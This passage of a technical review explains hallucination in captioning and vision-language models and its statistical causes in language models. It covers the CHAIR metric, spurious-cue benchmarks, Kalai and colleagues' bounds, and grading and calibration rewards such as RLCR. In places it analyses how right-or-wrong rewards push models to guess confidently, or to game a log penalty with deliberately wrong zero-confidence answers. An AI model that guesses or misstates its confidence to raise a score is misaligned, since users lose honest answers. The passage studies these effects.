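$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

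One of their models described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. The caption mentions three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), so its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3 and its $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. If a second caption mentioned two objects, both present, the two captions together would have a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of 1/5 and a $\text{CHAIR}_s$ of 1/2.

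Rohrbach and colleagues determined which objects were present by combining the object labels in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with the captions people had written for those photographs. Either source alone missed some objects, which made the hallucination rate look too high. Their hallucination metric, CHAIR, covers only 80 kinds of object and does not count objects that a model's caption leaves out.

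On the usual test photographs, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions contained a hallucinated object. Older quality scores often did not penalize these errors. CIDEr, which compares a caption with human ones, gave 0.87 to the caption with the hallucinated bench and 0.54 to a correct caption without it. Training a model called TopDown to maximize CIDEr raised its score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of its captions with hallucinations from 8.4% to 13.6%.

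Researchers still use CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, uses it to score detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, whereas the 2018 captions averaged about nine words. Longer descriptions give a model more chances to fail $\text{CHAIR}_s$. If each mention of an object had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a caption with three mentions would contain an error 14% of the time and one with 20 mentions 64% of the time. The $\text{CHAIR}_s$ scores from the two periods are therefore not comparable.

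### Does the error come from the image or from the words?

Rohrbach and colleagues compared the captioning errors with the predictions of two simpler models. An image model predicted which objects a photograph contained, and a language model predicted the next word from the previous words without seeing the photograph. One caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The image model's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork", so the captioning model seems to have added the fork because the word was likely to come next.

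They then removed parts of TopDown one after another to produce five versions. The versions that hallucinated more tended to make errors that matched the language model's, while those that hallucinated less made errors that matched the image model's. Hallucination increased most when the researchers replaced the features of separate image regions with one summary of the whole picture, which raised the share of captions with a hallucination from 14.2% to 25.7%. This fits the kitchen example, because a model that can't make out the worktop can rely only on the 9 to 1 expectation.

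Hallucination also increased when the test captions contained pairs of objects that never appeared together in the training captions. For TopDown, the share of captions with a hallucination rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. One model, Neural Baby Talk, improved on this test, but its object detector had been trained on some of the test photographs.

Models tended to report a nonexistent laptop when an image contained a cat, and a nonexistent chair when it contained a dog. These pairings suggest that co-occurrence causes the errors but don't establish it, because photographs with cats also differ from other photographs in lighting, furniture and viewpoint.

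### Hallucinations that the model was unsure about

If the model gives "sink" a probability of only 0.69, its uncertainty could serve as a warning. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) tested this with four captioning models on MSCOCO. It measured uncertainty as the entropy of the next-word probabilities. With natural logarithms, an even choice among 55 words has an entropy of 4.0.

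Hallucinated objects were more common at higher entropy in all four models. Xiao and Wang also checked by hand whether the verbs in about 400 captions per model matched the photographs. The table gives the share of verbs that did not.

| Model | Entropy up to 0.8 | Entropy 2.4 to 3.2 | Entropy above 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0% | 12.9% | 31.0% |
| Att2In | 0% | 6.6% | 22.0% |
| BUTD | 0% | 12.8% | 25.5% |
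| Transformer | 3.0% | 8.8% | 43.8% |

To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, they trained ensembles of five networks and used the disagreement measure introduced earlier. Hallucination had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.36 with epistemic uncertainty and 0.13 to 0.30 with aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic correlation was higher in every model, though only slightly for FC (0.313 against 0.299). All of these correlations are weak. One reason may be that entropy is also high when several words would be suitable. In one example, a model was very uncertain about the word "motorcycle", which correctly described a motorcycle covered in vines.

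The second task was to write sentences from Wikipedia tables. Xiao and Wang ranked the sentences by average uncertainty and had people check three groups. Of the most uncertain 5%, 41.3% were faithful to the table, compared with 78.9% of the middle 5% and 99.0% of the least uncertain 5%.

They then tested the modified beam search described earlier, which penalizes candidates for uncertainty. With the strongest penalty on epistemic uncertainty, the share of hallucinated objects in BUTD's captions fell from 5.5% to 3.6%, but the captions also mentioned fewer objects, 6,493 instead of 7,328. By these totals, they lost about four correct mentions for every hallucination avoided. A strong penalty on aleatoric uncertainty was worse, lowering the hallucination share only to 4.1% and making 28.4% of the captions generic, such as a statement that there was no image to describe.

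The benefit on tables was less certain. A moderate penalty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84%, but with 100 sentences per setting, chance could explain the difference. Fluency fell from 92% to 83%.

Many hallucinations in these systems were therefore not confident errors, and a detector based on uncertainty could have flagged some of them. But Xiao and Wang acknowledge that a very confident model can still hallucinate, as the Transformer's 3.0% in the lowest uncertainty band shows. Like the classifier ensembles discussed earlier, their five networks could also all learn to predict a sink where one is usual, and so disagree little when the image has none.

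### Photographs with and without the cue

Researchers often test newer vision-language models, which are chatbots that accept images, with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for misleading cues. For each object, GPT-4 proposed up to 32 things that often appear beside it, and an object detector ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each of these cues. The researchers then compared a model's answers on the photographs that showed a cue most clearly and least clearly. For birds, the most misleading cue for the model LLaVA was a feeder.

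The table gives the rate at which models answered "yes" when the object was absent.

| Model | ImageNet: with cue / without | COCO: with cue / without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.1% / 0.5% | 13.5% / 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.8% / 1.9% | 6.8% / 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 9.0% / 0.5% | 18.1% / 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 18.4% / 1.0% | 21.8% / 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% / 0.2% | 11.2% / 1.4% |

The rates with the cue were about 5 to 26 times as high as those without it. The pattern persists in at least one recent small model, Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, but the study didn't include any of the largest current systems.

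These figures come from the worst cue for each object, which Hosseini and colleagues chose after seeing the answers. The largest of 32 noisy gaps would usually be positive even if no cue had any effect. The researchers compared their gaps with a random baseline and found evidence of a real effect, but choosing the worst cue still makes the typical effect look larger than it is.

The comparison is also between different photographs, and one with a feeder may contain a small unlabelled bird or a shape that resembles one. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024) has a similar limitation. It tests models on absent objects and sounds that usually accompany what a recording contains. This can show that errors follow common pairings, but not that the visible item in the pair caused them.

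Hosseini and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the parts of each image that contained the object before the network processed them. On COCO, Qwen2-VL then reported the missing object in 35.3% of photographs with a strong cue and 15.1% of those with a weak one. Llama-3.2 and LLaVA gave similar results. The models did not process the object itself, so it can't explain these answers, although the gap it left may have revealed its outline. The strong and weak cues still appeared in different photographs, so other differences between the photographs could account for some of the contrast.

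The expectation also comes from the vision encoder, the part that processes the image before the language model receives it. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the encoder's features. Without the cue, these classifiers also recognized objects less often, by about 6 percentage points on average, which was close to the drop for Qwen2-VL as a whole.

That may help explain why instructions did little. Telling the models to avoid misleading background cues raised the hallucination rate when a cue was present, from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA and from 9.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL. Asking for a general description before the answer lowered the rates to 5.6% for LLaVA and 4.0% for Qwen2-VL, but both models also recognized fewer real objects in photographs without the cue. LLaVA's accuracy on those photographs fell from 85.2% to 72.0%, so part of the improvement may have come from answering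 "no" more often.

### Editing the photograph

A stronger test changes the cue and leaves the rest of the image alone. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,387 edited versions of 757 COCO photographs, each with one object replaced by another that rarely appears with the other objects in the scene. They then asked models about three things: absent objects that often appear with the removed one, an object that remained, and the new object.

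| Model | Wrong about absent objects: before / after | Drop in accuracy on the remaining object | Missed the new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8% / 14.6% | 5.4 points | 7.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6% / 20.5% | 2.8 points | 29.3% |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 18.9% / 17.8% | 4.5 points | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% / 7.5% | 3.6 points | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6% / 12.3% | 8.1 points | 21.4% |
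| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% / 1.9% | 1.8 points | 27.3% |

The first column of results is the most relevant to hallucination. If the visible companion causes the error, removing it should make the error less common. Removing it eliminated about 40% of Kimi-VL's wrong answers, but for six of the nine models tested, the improvement was at most 1.5 percentage points, and several of those differences could easily be due to chance. A single companion therefore appears to have a real effect in some models but only a small one in most.

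The experiment measures only what one object adds when the others are present, so context as a whole could still have a large effect. Replacing the stove in a kitchen, for example, leaves the worktop, the cupboards and the kettle, which all still suggest a sink.

The other two measures are harder to interpret. The edit may blur or damage the object that stays, which would lower accuracy even if co-occurrence played no role. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and discarded poor images by hand. A model might miss the new object because it is unexpected or because the generator drew it badly, and the benchmark doesn't separate these causes by showing the same object in a setting where it belongs. Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to spurious correlations, citing Qwen2.5-VL's 27.3%. But that model also missed 30% of the ordinary companion objects in the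 original photographs and was rarely wrong about absent ones, so it may have been more inclined to answer "no".

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for cues that had misled a model in ordinary use. They began with 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly due to a spurious cue, and people confirmed 194. In one case, an umbrella suggested rain on a sunny day. For each confirmed error, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept the 124 cues that lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

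With only ten images containing each cue and ten without it, some harmless cues would pass the test by chance. If each of the three models were right on 70% of the images with or without the cue, and all their answers were independent, a harmless cue would pass about 29% of the time. The actual pass rate was 64%, so most of the retained cues probably mislead at least one model. About a third of the retained cues involve objects that commonly appear together. Others involve a dominant figure in the scene, or a resemblance, as when a mannequin is mistaken for a person.

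The researchers then tested 15 models on the 124 original questions. Scores ranged from 17.3% for GPT-4o to 35.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all below the 40.7% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's score is low by design because the set consists of questions it had answered wrongly, but the other models' low scores show that different models tend to fail on the same questions. On the generated images with the cue, the best model, o4-mini, scored 50.5%, compared with 83.7% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

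Training Qwen2.5-VL on generated images with misleading cues raised its accuracy on cues it had not trained on from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang, Lee and colleagues think that models can learn to ignore shortcuts in general, and that they lose accuracy because shortcuts are often useful. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to avoid whichever answer the scene most obviously suggests, which would also help on misleading images and hurt on ordinary ones.

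Benchmarks from 2026 also use edited images. *ReactBench* (2026) describes three ways in which context leads models to report an absent object: a visible part suggests its usual counterpart, an activity suggests its usual participant, or the scene alone suggests the object. In a related example, the edit changed an object's attribute, and a model's written reasoning first described the change and then explained it away in favour of the usual attribute. *HII-DPO* (2026) reports hallucinations that persist after an object is erased from a typical scene.

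Editing images also has a weakness, because image generators learn from collections of photographs similar to those used to train image-describing models. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that unambiguous images of unusual scenes were difficult to produce, and that the failures were consistent with generators favouring familiar arrangements. If the generator puts back a trace of the expected object during editing, a model that reports the object is partly right.

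Even a perfect image edit can show only that a stove in the picture makes a model report a sink that is not there. Testing whether the model learned this because stoves and sinks often appear together in its training data requires changing that data. Biten et al. did this for captioning models, as Ji and colleagues describe, and hallucination fell. No study described here did the same with the pretraining data of a large vision-language model, and *HII-DPO* offers co-occurrence in the training data only as a possible, partial explanation.

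### How confident do the models say they are?

The main results from Hosseini, Xu, and Yang, Lee and their colleagues concern whether models answer correctly, not how confident they are. Studies of confidence have mostly used other kinds of images. *Know What You do not Know* asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now old, to give a percentage with each answer. The researchers damaged the images with noise, blur or compression at five levels of severity and collected more than 3,700 answers.

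The test used 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks. On the easy questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model at every level of image damage. Most confidence scores were between 80% and 100%. GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After some noise was added to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. On the hard questions, calibration error rose with the damage because confidence fell more slowly than accuracy.

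In the counting tasks, the models had to give a 95% confidence range for each count. In most cases, fewer than a quarter of these ranges contained the true number. The models' best guesses were often close, but the ranges around them were too narrow.

GPT-4V had the lowest calibration error and declined to answer hard questions more often than the other models. The calibration error excludes refusals, so part of GPT-4V's advantage may come from skipping images it would have got wrong. The sample is also small, since the thousands of answers come from only 78 questions.

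This overconfidence on damaged images can't be attributed to co-occurrence. Damaged images test how models respond to weak visual evidence, not whether a clearly visible object leads them to report an absent one that often appears with it.

A model's stated confidence may also depend little on the reasoning behind its answer. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, compared the confidence that models reported with and without access to their own written reasoning, and found that it was largely insensitive to the reasoning's content. A model could correct itself repeatedly, arrive at a wrong answer and still report high confidence. Training for better calibration sometimes made this insensitivity worse, and neither expected calibration error (ECE) nor AUROC revealed the problem. A model could achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each type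 of question, without checking the particular image.

*VL-Calibration* (2026) argues that when a model reports a single confidence score, expectations from language are likely to hide its uncertainty about the image. Its method trains models to report one confidence for perception and another for reasoning. In the kitchen example, the single score was 0.69, although the view of the worktop alone favoured "no sink" by 4 to 1. A separate score for perception could reveal that conflict, unless the expectation had already influenced the vision encoder's output.

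## Why do language models state false facts instead of saying they do not know?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A language model that predicts text well will produce wrong birthdays even if every sentence in its training data is true, and researchers can estimate how often. Errors like these can therefore occur without a spurious correlation, and without the flawed training text or random word choice that Ji and colleagues list among the causes. Developers can then train the model to decline questions about birthdays, but the usual way of grading language models rewards guessing.

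### Facts without a pattern

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn. Arbitrary facts include a person's birthday or what a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can only memorize these, much as Zhang and colleagues' networks had to memorize random labels, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it work out the next person's.

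Suppose a training set has ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different local councillor's. Two of the ten statements, or 20%, are therefore about someone who appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about somebody new. The reasoning is that if we set aside any one of the ten statements, its subject is missing from the other nine only if that person appears once. The estimate is rough for a set this small but becomes close with millions of statements.

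About 20% of the output of a model that imitates this source well must therefore be about people outside its training set. For each of them, the model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, only one of which is correct, so its error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or just under 20%.

Kalai and Vempala prove a version of this for any training method. With a probability of at least 99%,

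$$H \ge M - C - 300\,\frac{F}{W} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

$H$ is the rate at which the model generates false statements, and $M$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents $n$. $F/W$ is the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones. $C$ measures miscalibration. Here, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in the source.

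The proof assumes that the documents are drawn independently from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and that all of these facts are true. It also assumes that the training data give no hint about which other statements are true, so every statement missing from the data is equally likely to be true. A looser version allows some differences in likelihood but gives a weaker bound. The model generates text without a prompt.

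If $M$ is 20%, $n$ is a million and there are ten million plausible falsehoods for every truth, a perfectly calibrated model must produce false statements at least 19.3% of the time. The bound is useful for facts about what people ate for lunch, but not for birthdays, because each person has only 364 wrong dates. The third term is then 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound no longer guarantees that the model will produce any false statements.

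The 2025 paper repairs this and adds questions, as well as training examples in which the reply is "I don't know". For $N$ training examples and at least $E$ wrong answers to each question, the new bound is

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data, and $\delta$ again measures miscalibration. Take 100 million examples about birthdays, 20% of them about people whose birthday appears only once. A calibrated model must then give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

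### Error without overconfidence

The model in this example makes many errors, but it isn't overconfident. It gives each possible date for an unfamiliar person a probability of 1/365, and each date is right 1/365 of the time. But the sentence it generates contains only one date and doesn't show that the other 364 were equally likely. Someone with access to the probabilities could immediately see that the date was a guess.

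A model could avoid these errors by reciting only birthdays from its training set. It would then put no probability on new people, who make up 20% of the source, so $\delta$ would be 0.2 and the lower bound would fall below zero. Calibration here means matching the source text, so a model that says "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday is miscalibrated if people in the source rarely say that, although its confidence in the answers it gives may be exactly right.

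The bound covers only part of what people call hallucination. There is no statistical reason for a model to get a fact wrong if it appears many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that most books and articles are mentioned many times, because authors and publishers advertise them widely. Invented references, like the nonexistent court cases that lawyers were fined $5,000 for citing, therefore need another explanation, such as the model's limited capacity. The bound also doesn't explain summaries that contradict their source article, since a system could check each summary against the article and discard the bad ones.

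It also leaves out facts that partly follow a pattern. If some people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn this and make fewer mistakes about what they eat. But a partial pattern can make a wrong guess more probable, as when a surname suggests the wrong nationality. The model can make these errors with high confidence, unlike wrong guesses at a birthday.

### Generating is at least as hard as judging

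The 2025 paper places birthdays within a more general result, which connects generating text to classification. Imagine a test in which half of the items are true statements from the training source and half are falsehoods, drawn evenly from a set of plausible ones. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model's probability for it exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

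$$\text{error rate in generation} \ge 2 \times \text{error rate on the test} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ is the number of true statements. Let $A$ be the set of statements above the threshold. Then $\delta$ is the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in $A$ and the share of the source text that does.

The proof adds the rates of two kinds of mistake, accepting falsehoods and rejecting true statements. The model accepts a falsehood only if it assigns it a probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of all falsehoods it accepts is no larger than its probability of generating one of those accepted falsehoods. Any true statement it rejects lies outside $A$. The share of the source text outside $A$ is at most $\delta$ more than the share of the model's own output outside $A$. The output outside $A$ consists of falsehoods and at most $|V|$ true statements, each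 of which has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Falsehoods and true statements each make up half of the test, so adding the share of falsehoods accepted to the share of source text rejected gives twice the test's error rate, which yields the bound.

For questions about birthdays, the threshold is 1/364. If a model gives every date a probability of 1/365 for an unfamiliar person, it rejects that person's true birthday, because 1/365 is below the threshold. These birthdays make up 20% of the true statements. Half the test statements are true, so the rejected birthdays are 10% of the test. Doubling that gives 20% again.

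This result means that anything that causes mistakes in classification also causes mistakes in generation. One cause is that the facts have no pattern. Another is that a pattern exists but the model can't represent it. For example, trigram models, dominant in the 1980s, predicted each word from the two before it. They could not tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. Any such model gets at least half of these sentences wrong.

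DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word in chunks of several letters, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. Distribution shift is another cause of false answers. For example, some models wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, possibly because the question is rare in training text.

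### Why pretraining favours calibration

These bounds would matter little if $\delta$ were usually large. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason why it should be small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every statement in $A$ by a number $s$, then rescale so that everything adds up to 1. The slope of the cross-entropy loss at $s = 1$ is

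$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

where $\hat p(A)$ is the share of the model's output in $A$ and $p(A)$ the share of the source text. The size of this slope is $\delta$. If the model puts 90% of its output in $A$ and the source only 80%, multiplying by 0.44 brings the two into line and lowers the loss by 0.044. Training should find such an easy improvement, so a well-trained model should have little miscalibration left at this threshold. Expected calibration error (ECE) is more demanding, because it combines the gaps at many levels of confidence.

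Guo and colleagues' image networks became overconfident under the same loss, but they were trained on a small dataset hundreds of times over. This argument concerns the loss on new text from the same source as the training text, and a language model trained on most of its text only a few times has less opportunity to overfit.

OpenAI published early evidence in its 2023 report on GPT-4, and both papers reprint the plots. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy. The match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for responses they want. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a tradeoff for reducing hallucination. The plots can't confirm that, because they show calibration on questions with four answer choices, not how often the model made things up.

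### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim, made by several writers, that language models will always hallucinate. A system with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers could reply to anything it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* also rejects the claim, despite its title. Its bounds apply to models that closely imitate their source text, and developers don't have to stop at such models.

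The counterexample shows that a system without hallucinations is possible, but it would be a poor chatbot. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The practical question is how many useful answers a model must give up to avoid a given number of false ones.

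### How grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. An answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining scores zero.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 30. A second model gives the same 70 answers but guesses on the other 30 and gets three right. On a benchmark that counts only correct answers, the second model scores higher, 73 to 70, despite making 27 false statements. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its guidelines may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

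They propose telling the model in each question how sure it should be before answering. With a threshold of $t$, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If $p$ is the chance of being right, the expected score of an answer is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ turns this into $p - t$, so answering pays only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

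| Threshold $t$ | Cost of an error | Expected score at $p = 0.6$ | At $p = 0.8$ | At $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) At a threshold of 0.5, the model that guesses scores 46, while the model that abstains still scores 70.

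Earlier versions of the American SAT penalized wrong answers, and researchers have used similar penalties in hallucination tests. The new elements are stating the confidence threshold openly and adding it to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers rarely and one that answers often may each score best under different penalties, and there is no neutral way to choose between them. When the question states the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's error rates across thresholds, without asking it for a probability.

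Published hallucination rates depend on whether errors are counted as a share of all questions or only of those the model answered. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions and gets ten wrong has an error rate of 10% by the first measure and 20% by the second. A low rate may reflect more knowledge, more abstention, or access to a search engine. Even with search, right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

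It is uncertain how much of today's hallucination comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues support their claim with an argument about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, but not with an experiment that changes the grading and measures the result. The link is more direct when developers use right-or-wrong scores as the reward in training. *KARL* (2026) reports that such rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention and led to high hallucination rates.

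*KARL* also shows that a penalty alone may not be a good replacement. It tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. The model could collapse into abstaining on everything. This can happen because Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, generates several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If a hard question gets six wrong answers and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.75, so both abstentions are above average. Many questions like this push the model towards abstaining everywhere. Once every response to a question is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model stops learning from that question.

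*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses this problem in models that search for information. The basic reward for abstaining is $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's estimated chance of answering a question correctly, so answering has the higher expected reward when $p$ is above 0.5. The method then adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how often the model should abstain across a batch of questions, to keep the model from collapsing into always answering or always abstaining.

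### Calibration when answers vary in wording

A scoring rule with thresholds is useful only if something in the model tracks its chance of being right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured this by asking each model the same question 50 times, with random sampling, and grouping the replies by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer counted together. If 35 replies name Canberra and 15 name Sydney, the model's answer is Canberra and its confidence is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions with a confidence of 0.7, its most common answer is right 70% of the time.

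Researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models. Nearly all the base models, which have only been pretrained, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. This held even for models with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate models were not better calibrated. A small model makes many more errors than a large one, but its replies also disagree with one another more often.

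This is good evidence that a model can make frequent errors without being overconfident, as Kalai and Vempala describe. But it is an average over each collection of questions, so the model could still be confidently wrong on a small group of them, as with the wolf classifier.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result much as Kalai and colleagues explain a small $\delta$. If a model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 0.7, it could lower its loss by making every wording of its leading answer slightly less probable. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. But a model generates text one token at a time, so it would have to start adjusting at the first token, which it can do only if it can already estimate how its own answers will be distributed. The theory doesn't require the model to have any information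 about which answer is right.

The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture, but researchers tested one of its implications. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, which answers each model would give. Models that did this easily were also better calibrated.

Further training that doesn't use cross-entropy was one cause of poor calibration. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, trained further on preferred and rejected replies, was clearly not. Across the study, models trained to follow instructions were often overconfident.

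The second was reasoning in writing before answering, because a model usually can't predict the result of a calculation before doing it. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems became underconfident. On one set of school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. If 30 of 50 replies gave that answer, a confidence of 0.6 would be far too low. Models trained to follow instructions were also underconfident on those problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

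In 2026, Mattei and Loureiro summarized evidence that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but that reinforcement learning and written reasoning can both worsen their calibration. They cite attempts to correct this with temperature scaling.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Sampling 50 replies to every question is expensive, so developers would prefer a model that states its confidence once, in words. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence $q$. Its reward is

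$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts.

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the model gets the highest expected reward, $p^2$, by stating a confidence of $q = p$. With $p = 0.6$, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, stating 0.9 earns 0.27 and stating certainty earns 0.20. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

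Other rewards can remove that second incentive. If the reward were the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding a point for right answers doesn't always fix this. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 0.3 probability of being right, given with that stated confidence, has an expected reward of −0.31. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds the 1 point earned for a right answer.

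Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy / ECE |
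|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an ECE of 0.37, exactly what a model would have if it were right 63% of the time and always claimed to be certain. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.50, so the confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.69 and nearly eliminated the calibration error, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On mathematics problems, it lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy.

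The base model's ECE of 0.53 was calculated from the confidence that the model wrote down. Nakkiran and colleagues, who found good calibration in base models, instead measured confidence by how often a model repeated an answer. A model can be well calibrated by that measure and still write "95%" after nearly every answer, so the two results do not contradict each other.

For the model with the right-or-wrong reward, token probabilities were about as badly calibrated as stated confidence, but they separated right answers from wrong ones much better. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.72. Such a model has usually reached an answer in its reasoning before it writes the final one, which raises the probability of the answer's tokens even when the reasoning was unsound.

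Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards still had an ECE of 0.34 when instructed to analyse its uncertainty, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without that analysis.

The gain carried over only partly to other subjects. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and when the model gave several incompatible answers to a question from another dataset, its stated confidences often added up to more than 1. The reward trains the model to match its confidence to its accuracy on the training questions, so if a misleading pattern held throughout those questions, the model would also earn a high reward for being confident in answers based on that pattern.

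### Attempts to improve on RLCR

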